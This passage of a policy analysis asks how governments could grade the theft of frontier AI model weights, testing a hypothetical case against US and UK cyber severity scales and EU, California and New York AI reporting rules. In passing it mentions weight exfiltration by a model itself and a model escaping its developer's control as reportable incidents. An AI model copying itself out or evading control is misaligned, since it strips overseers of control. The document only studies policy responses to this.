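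The schema's published chart also lists what an attacker might intend, from physical damage at the top to defacing a website at the bottom. Stealing sensitive information comes below making a key service unavailable. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, tells officials to consider an incident's scope and scale as well as the type of activity. They could therefore place stolen frontier weights above an ordinary data theft, but the draft gives no rule for how far above.

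Under the draft plan, a level 2 incident may involve some of the federal coordination arrangements, while an incident at level 3 or above counts as a "significant cyber incident" and will typically involve all of them. Agencies can then form a joint group in which the FBI leads the investigation, CISA leads technical help to the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

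A high severity level does not bring the lab compensation or oblige the government to retaliate. The homeland security secretary can separately declare a significant incident and release money from a federal recovery fund, but only if other resources are insufficient. The developer in the worked case would struggle to qualify because its systems still work and need little repair.

The public might never learn the incident's severity level. Under PPD-41, federal responders protect the details of an incident and generally let the victim decide whether to tell others, unless a public statement would serve a significant government interest. PYMNTS reported that the Trump administration planned to review and possibly revise the directive, but no replacement seems to have appeared.

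CISA describes the schema as "not intended to be a quantitative cyber risk analysis tool". It gives agencies common terms for describing how urgent an incident is, and a level 4 incident isn't twice as harmful as a level 2 one.

### CISA's score out of 100

CISA has a more numerical method, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes it as a weighted average of eight factors, which gives a score between 0 and 100:

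Score = Σ (weight of factor i × score on factor i) ÷ Σ (weight of factor i)

CISA then converts the score into a priority level that matches the six-level schema, except that it splits the lowest level in two.

Outsiders can't calculate the real score for a stolen model because the public version of the calculator, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses the agency's method with notional settings. The example below is therefore invented. It weights all eight factors equally and compares the worked case with a criminal attack that shuts down the same lab's services for a week.

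| Factor | Secret copy of the weights | Week-long shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 0 | 100 |
| Observed activity | 50 | 90 |
| Location in the network | 50 | 50 |
| Type of attacker | 100 | 60 |
| Information impact | 40 | 40 |
| Recoverability | 100 | 30 |
| Other sectors' dependence on the victim | 20 | 20 |
| Potential impact | 40 | 40 |
| **Average** | **50** | **54** |

The shutdown scores slightly higher than the theft, although the lab would recover from the shutdown in a week and could never get the stolen copy back. If functional impact counted double, the theft would score 44 and the shutdown 59.

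The theft has no functional impact because the developer's services continue as usual. Its information impact fits CISA's category "proprietary information breach", which includes trade secrets and would also cover a stolen price list. The category is fourth in a list of eight that runs from no impact to the destruction of a critical system.

The recoverability score depends on what the official thinks the lab has to recover. CISA's example of an unrecoverable incident is one in which an attacker steals sensitive data and posts it publicly. In the worked case, nobody has posted the weights, but the developer can't retrieve them from a foreign intelligence service, so the table gives the maximum score. An official who thinks only of servers could say that there is nothing to restore and enter zero, which would lower the theft's overall score from 50 to about 38.

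CISA defines the last factor, potential impact, as the national effect if the victim's services stopped completely. This definition suits a power company, but for an AI lab it measures how much the country relies on the lab's products and leaves out what an enemy could do with a copy of its model. A lab that had released nothing would score close to zero on this factor, even if it held the most dangerous model in the world.

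CISA may also never score the theft. Civilian federal agencies must notify it within an hour of identifying an incident on their systems, but under the same guidelines private companies report voluntarily. If the spy stole a copy of the model that the developer had given a civilian agency for testing, the agency would have to report the theft to CISA. If CISA rated the incident High, it would suggest that the agency declare a "major incident", which agencies must report to Congress within seven days. Neither reporting duty would apply if the spy stole the model from the developer's own network.

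### The two British scales

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses six categories, with 1 as the most serious. They depend largely on the kind of victim and the damage done:

- **Category 1, national emergency:** sustained disruption of essential services, or an effect on national security, that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to deaths
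- **Category 2, highly significant:** serious impact on central government, essential services, a large part of the population or the economy
- **Category 3, significant:** serious impact on a large organisation or on wider or local government, or a considerable risk to central government or essential services
- **Categories 4 to 6:** successively smaller organisations and risks, down to an attack on an individual

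Who responds depends on the category. For category 1, ministers normally take charge through COBR, the government's emergency committee. The NCSC usually leads on category 2 and can escalate to COBR.

If the theft in the worked case happened at a British lab, it would probably be in category 3. The lab is a large organisation, and losing control of a $1 billion model is a serious impact even if sales don't fall. A hostile state with a strong hacking model also poses a considerable risk to government. Category 1 covers attacks that affect national security, but only if they lead to severe consequences or deaths, and there are none on the day of discovery. Putting the theft in category 2 would require evidence of harm to the whole economy, which nobody would have yet.

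The NCSC counted 204 incidents in the top three categories in the year to August 2025, only 18 of them in category 2. A theft of frontier weights would therefore be in category 3 with well over 100 other incidents from that year, including attacks whose effects ended within days.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) is an independent body with links to the insurance industry. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), it ranks incidents from 1 to 5 (most severe) on factors such as financial impact and the number of people or organisations affected. Ciaran Martin, former head of the NCSC, leads its technical committee. A grade has no legal effect, but it gives insurers and the public a common reference.

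In October 2025, the CMC rated that year's cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover as category 3. The attack stopped the carmaker's production for about five weeks. The CMC estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, mostly suppliers and dealerships. It could make these estimates because the lost production, cancelled orders and idle suppliers left records.

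The CMC would not grade the worked case, because it considers only events that could cost Britain more than £100 million and that affect several organisations. The theft affects one lab, whose sales continue. If the thief later used the model to shut down British hospitals, the CMC could grade that attack by the losses it caused, but the grade would not include the theft that made the attack possible.

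This is a sensible way to grade incidents for insurers, who pay for interrupted business and repairs. But it doesn't show that the Jaguar Land Rover attack did Britain more harm than the theft of a frontier model would.

### When AI laws require a report

European and American lawmakers have written rules specifically for AI incidents. The rules differ most on whether a theft of weights must be reported even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

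| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is theft of weights reportable? | When it is a serious cybersecurity breach | When it results in death or bodily injury | When it results in death or bodily injury |
| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report? | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
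| Threshold for a catastrophe | None for reporting | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

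- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount in euros, and it doesn't mention stolen weights. A theft that only copies the weights causes none of the listed harms on the day it happens, so a developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

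The code of practice that accompanies the Act makes that argument much harder to make. Developers can sign it to show that they comply, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have. Its safety and security chapter sets a five-day deadline for a first report on serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and names exfiltration of weights as an example, including exfiltration by the model itself. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. These deadlines rank incidents by how soon the AI Office wants to be told, which is the closest the EU rules come to a severity scale.

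In the worked case, the five days start when the developer discovers the theft, so the first report would reach the AI Office a little over three months after the copying. The developer would describe the chain of events and the resulting harm, but would not have to grade the harm. It would then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It isn't clear when the theft would count as resolved, since a foreign state would still have the file.

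The Act applies to developers that put models on the European market, and the model in the worked case is unreleased, so there is some room to dispute whether the Act covers it. But the European Commission treats the duties for the most capable models as covering a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. A developer that already sells other models in Europe would therefore be unwise to assume that an unreleased model is exempt.

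California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines is the unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. One injury is enough, but a theft that has caused no death or injury doesn't count, so the developer in the worked case would have nothing to report under this definition when it discovered the theft.

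A second kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk. The theft in the worked case doesn't qualify, even though the stolen model cost $1 billion to train. The law requires more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and the developer still has its model. The theft also fails the requirement that the damage come from something the model does, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

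Suppose the thief's hackers then use the model to direct an attack on a power grid, causing $900 million in damage but no injuries. The theft still isn't reportable. It becomes reportable if a patient dies because a hospital loses power and someone can trace the death to the stolen model. The developer would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer may be the last to discover the incident, because it can't see what happens on the thief's servers.

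SB 53 does address theft prevention, by requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of the cost of training the model in the worked case.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter in the version the legislature first passed, in June 2025. It counted a theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage. Under that wording, the developer in the worked case would probably have had to report the theft, because a hostile state having a capable model is good evidence of increased risk.

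Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Its deadline is 72 hours, shorter than California's. The first version would have required a developer to report the worked case within three days, but the amended act doesn't require a report because the theft hurt nobody.

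In October 2026, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to report to him. Its charter proposes examining whether AI labs should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to media accounts cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a rule would give CISA more thefts to score, but officials would still have to decide how severe the theft of a model is compared with the disruption of a service.

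## Why has no government adopted a measure?

The American and British cyber scales were designed for other kinds of incidents, so officials can grade a stolen model on them only by stretching their definitions. Recent AI laws require some reports but include no scale for grading incidents. These gaps are the main evidence that no government has adopted a measure, but the evidence is indirect, because an agency may have a classified or unpublicised method.

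Two other documents suggest that the government has no such measure. *AI Emergency Preparedness* noted in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI-related risks. In April 2026, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would order the government to assess the consequences of model copying. They would have had less reason to introduce it if agencies already measured those consequences.

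### The worked case under each measure

The table shows the results for the worked case. The cyberattack figures are based on the invented risks from earlier, and the 1% chance of catastrophe is a guess.

| Measure | Result | How serious the theft looks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the training run | $1 billion | A major loss, although the developer still has its model |
| Replacement cost after six months | $577 million | Smaller, and still falling |
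| Developer's lost sales, if the thief keeps the copy secret | None | Harmless |
| Lead time gained | 4 months at most | Two-thirds of the country's lead |
| Expected harm from cyberattacks | $26 million to $52 million | Minor beside the cost of the model |
| Expected harm from a 1% added chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | $10 billion | A national disaster |
| Insider's sentencing range | From 15–21 months to 24–30 years | Depends on the loss the judge accepts |
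| US cyber severity schema | Probably level 3 of 5 | High |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Probably category 3, where 1 is the worst | Significant, like well over 100 other incidents in a year |
| UK Cyber Monitoring Centre | No grade | Outside the scale |
| California's SB 53 | No report unless someone is hurt | Below the threshold |

The highest dollar figure is nearly 400 times the lowest nonzero one. Averaging the figures would make no sense, because one is the thief's savings and another is the harm that strangers might suffer in an attack.

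The measures also rank incidents differently. The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, so it was far worse by financial loss than secretly copying an AI model would be if the developer lost no sales. The copying would be worse by lead time, because stopping a car factory doesn't give a rival a better AI model. A government that adopted either measure would be deciding in advance which kind of incident to treat as worse.

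### The official steps of 2026

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In the memorandum, office director Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes promises to encourage information sharing, help companies detect copying and work with them to hold copiers accountable. IAPS wants further policy to add specific accountability mechanisms and address the copiers' access to advanced chips.

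Kratsios gave one clue about severity when he wrote that models built by covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. That makes distillation less severe than theft of the complete weights, but it doesn't indicate how much less.

A duty to assess damage appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. In that version, the Secretary of State would have 180 days to establish, among other things:

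- which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and which governments helped them
- how many attacks anyone attempted in the previous two calendar years, as far as officials can tell
- the "economic and national security consequences" of the successful ones

The bill sets no unit, method or scale for measuring the consequences. Officials could comply with a dollar total, an estimate in months or a few paragraphs. The Commerce Department would update the report every year for three years, but the updates only have to add newly identified entities. Congress might therefore never get a second estimate to compare with the first.

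The assessment probably wouldn't cover the worked case either. The bill's opening statement mentions model weights, but the bill defines an extraction attack in terms of querying a model, which means sending it requests and collecting the answers. In the worked case, a spy copies the weights file with an insider's help, which doesn't require querying the model.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records a 43 to 0 vote for an amended version. Supporters then hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for this in June.

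In December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved three additions to the defence bill, all concerning chips or chipmaking equipment. H.R. 8283 wasn't among them, though the final package could still contain something on distillation. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the current Congress hasn't enacted H.R. 8283 by then, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to start again.

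The same deadline applies to the BLADE Act, a separate bill that Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim introduced with two colleagues in August. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) lists the bill's aims as exposing the foreign entities responsible, improving detection, and authorising export controls and financial sanctions. The announcement doesn't mention assessing the damage.

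### No known theft, and no view of the alternative

To test a measure, an analyst needs past cases with a known loss, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights. If an agency's method put the gain in the worked case at four months, the agency would have no earlier theft against which to check whether its estimates tend to be about right or three times too high.

Officials could still test parts of the estimate. They could give one team of hackers a frontier model without safeguards and another team the best open model, then compare how many targets each team breaks into. Sokhansanj also proposes a CAISI study of whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether it transfers or strips away the original model's safeguards. Such results would replace some of the guesses in an expected-harm calculation, but they wouldn't show how often a foreign government would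 choose to attack.

A harder problem is that no government can observe what would have happened without the theft. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Even if both claims are right, they only establish that copying took place. To express the loss in months or dollars, officials would need to know how good K3 would have been without Fable.

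Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its system of cooperating agents itself. He expects that stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Fedasiuk supports sanctions on labs that obtain access by fraud, so he has no obvious reason to understate the problem.

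A government could avoid arguing about each counterfactual by fixing a rule in advance. The rule might be to take the measured gap between the two countries on the day of the theft and subtract the time the thief needs to get the model running. In the worked case, that is six months minus two months, or four months. The answer could be wrong for any particular theft, but officials would calculate it the same way each time. Statisticians accept a similar compromise when they leave unpaid housework out of GDP.

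The rule would work only if people agreed on the gap. CAISI's estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from about two months to about eight, depending on whose choice of tests it used. Under the rule, the thief would have gained nothing if the gap was two months, but six months if it was eight.

### Secrecy and self-interest

A developer that reports a theft risks lawsuits, lost customers and a fall in its share price. To allow for this, H.R. 8283 would let victims choose whether to take part in the government's consultation and would bar the State Department from publishing their confidential information without permission. The report to Congress would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Any serious estimate of strategic loss would probably go in the annex, because it would draw on what American intelligence knows about the thief.

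A measure is harder to publish than to calculate. An agency could keep the evidence secret and announce only the number of thefts in each severity grade each year, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does with cyber incidents. But there are only a few frontier labs, so reporting even one serious theft would prompt speculation about which lab was the victim.

Outsiders would also have to trust a grade they couldn't check, based partly on information from people with a stake in the result. An American lab, for example, benefits from a high estimate of the damage done by Chinese distillation but a low estimate of the damage done by a theft from its own servers, especially if it is about to sell shares.

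Companies that depend on cheap Chinese models benefit from a low distillation figure, since a high one would make restrictions more likely. Chipmakers that want to sell to China may also prefer a low figure, and they can afford to lobby. Eastland quotes Senator Jim Banks telling Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill Banks had proposed. Sokhansanj worries more about the labs, warning that premature rules on distillation could protect AI companies' interests more than the public's.

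RAND has a procedure for conflicts of interest like this. According to Gekker and colleagues, it fully disclosed the writers' ties to security companies to the independent reviewers of *AI Security Priorities*, and asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured those companies. A government could review a damage estimate the same way, using reviewers with security clearances for the secret parts.

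Such a review is better at catching a biased method than a false input. Suppose a lab says its stolen training method halves the cost of training when it actually cuts it by only a fifth. The calculation would look sound, but for a thief planning three models at a total cost of $7 billion, it would estimate a saving of $3.5 billion instead of $1.4 billion.

### Values that fall and agencies that share the work

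An accurate estimate can also be out of date by the time anyone reads it. H.R. 8283 would require a report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, covering attacks from the two years before enactment. If training costs fall threefold a year, a model that cost $1 billion to train at the start of that period would cost a rival about $59 million to rebuild by the time the report was due.

If officials applied the same timetable to the worked case, starting on the day the developer discovered the theft, their report would come about ten months after the copying. The thief's country would have built an equal model of its own four months before that report.

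Accountants handle changing values by dating their valuations. Officials could likewise record the loss as of the day of the theft and revise the figure at fixed intervals. The original figure would be enough for a court or a historical record, but someone deciding what to do next month would need the revised one. In that revision, the thief's saving in training costs would probably have shrunk more than the danger of misuse.

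H.R. 8283 would split responsibility for producing these figures between agencies. The State Department would assess the attacks and publish a list of attackers. The Commerce Department would consult the victims, report to Congress and run a system for sharing information. A committee of several agencies would then vote on whether to restrict exports to the attackers.

Two House members introduced another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry agree on a definition of a distillation attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. H.R. 8283 already defines the term. If Congress passed both bills and the definitions differed, two parts of the government could count different numbers of attacks in the same year.

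Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders in Congress were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

This obstacle is the easiest to remove. Federal agencies already share one severity schema for cyber incidents, although no single agency handles every incident it covers. A president could order a similar scale for thefts from AI labs and name the agency that assigns the grades. The agencies would no doubt still disagree about individual thefts.

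### What researchers have proposed

Most researchers' proposals aim to help governments prevent a theft or respond to one. In the theft scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a foreign power steals a model, probably with an insider's help, which makes it close to the worked case. The developer had planned to pause work on the model because its safeguards weren't ready. The paper recommends putting most of the effort into preventing such a theft.

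Its other recommendations include regular interviews with lab employees, auditors inside the labs, emergency drills and clearer responsibilities for each agency. The interviews and audits would also give an analyst better information about what a thief had taken and when. The paper suggests written plans that specify what would trigger an emergency response. A trigger could be as simple as "a model above a certain capability threshold has left its developer's control", and wouldn't require a loss estimate.

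Gekker and colleagues asked 14 workshop participants to score possible priorities for AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked highest for importance, followed by better sharing of information about incidents. When the researchers ranked the priorities by cost-effectiveness, a coordinated plan for responding to incidents came third.

Neither top ten includes a method for measuring the loss from a theft. The closest item, ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness, is a framework that links particular AI capabilities to their possible effects on society and cybersecurity. But a deterrence strategy would soon raise the question of how to measure the loss, because a government that threatens a proportionate response has to decide what the response should be proportionate to.

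### One number, a grade or several indicators

Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) separates three concerns about distillation: that foreign competitors benefit from American research without paying for it, that a rival's military and intelligence services gain capabilities, and that the copied models may lack the original's safeguards. Dollars are a suitable measure of the first concern. Months of lead time come closer to measuring the second, and the third depends mostly on how likely misuse becomes.

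One way to combine such different losses is an ordinal grade, which ranks thefts from least to most serious without measuring how much worse one is than another. It would avoid false precision and might be enough for many decisions. An official deciding whether to wake a minister at night, for example, can use a grade such as "level 2" or "level 4". Gekker and colleagues ranked their security priorities using expert ratings instead of dollar values.

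But readers can't tell from a published grade how the grader weighed time against money. In the worked case, the stolen weights gain a rival four months and save it $577 million. Another theft, of a training method, might gain the rival only three months but save it $3.5 billion over several models. Which theft gets the higher grade depends on how much the grader thinks a month is worth.

Separate indicators would make that choice visible. For the worked case, officials could report that a foreign intelligence service has the complete weights, that nobody can recover them, that the thief has gained up to four months and can remove the safeguards, and that no attack is known so far. The intelligence agencies' damage assessments already cover several of these points for classified material, so officials could use them as a model.

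People who set budgets can fairly object that neither grades nor indicators show which security programme to buy. Suppose one programme would prevent one level 4 theft every ten years, and another at the same price would prevent three level 3 thefts in that time. An official who chooses the first has in effect decided that a level 4 theft is more than three times as bad as a level 3 theft, and an explicit number would at least let others challenge that judgement.

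Governments already use rough numbers for other difficult decisions, but these precedents offer only limited support for pricing a theft from an AI lab. The US transport department values a prevented death at $14.2 million, a figure based on many real decisions. A standard price for stolen weights could not be based on any confirmed thefts. Federal judges need only a reasonable estimate of loss when they sentence a thief, but in Linwei Ding's case the judge thought the sentencing guideline range was too low.

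Officials need a number less often to set penalties than to set budgets, since they can add a company to the export blacklist without one. But the House's China committee wants penalties "severe enough to deter" further copying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, and setting those would require an estimate of the copier's gain.

Officials setting a budget can start with the price of the protection and calculate how much a theft would have to cost to justify it. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual probability of theft from 5% to 3%. It breaks even if a theft would cost the country $5 billion, since 2% of $5 billion is $100 million. Officials then only have to judge whether a theft would cost more than that.

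In the worked case, the replacement cost and the expected harm from cyberattacks are each far below the programme's $5 billion cost. The programme is worth buying if officials think the theft adds at least a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If they count only the lost lead, they would have to value each of the four months at $1.25 billion, about 20 times the $64 million a month implied by replacement cost.
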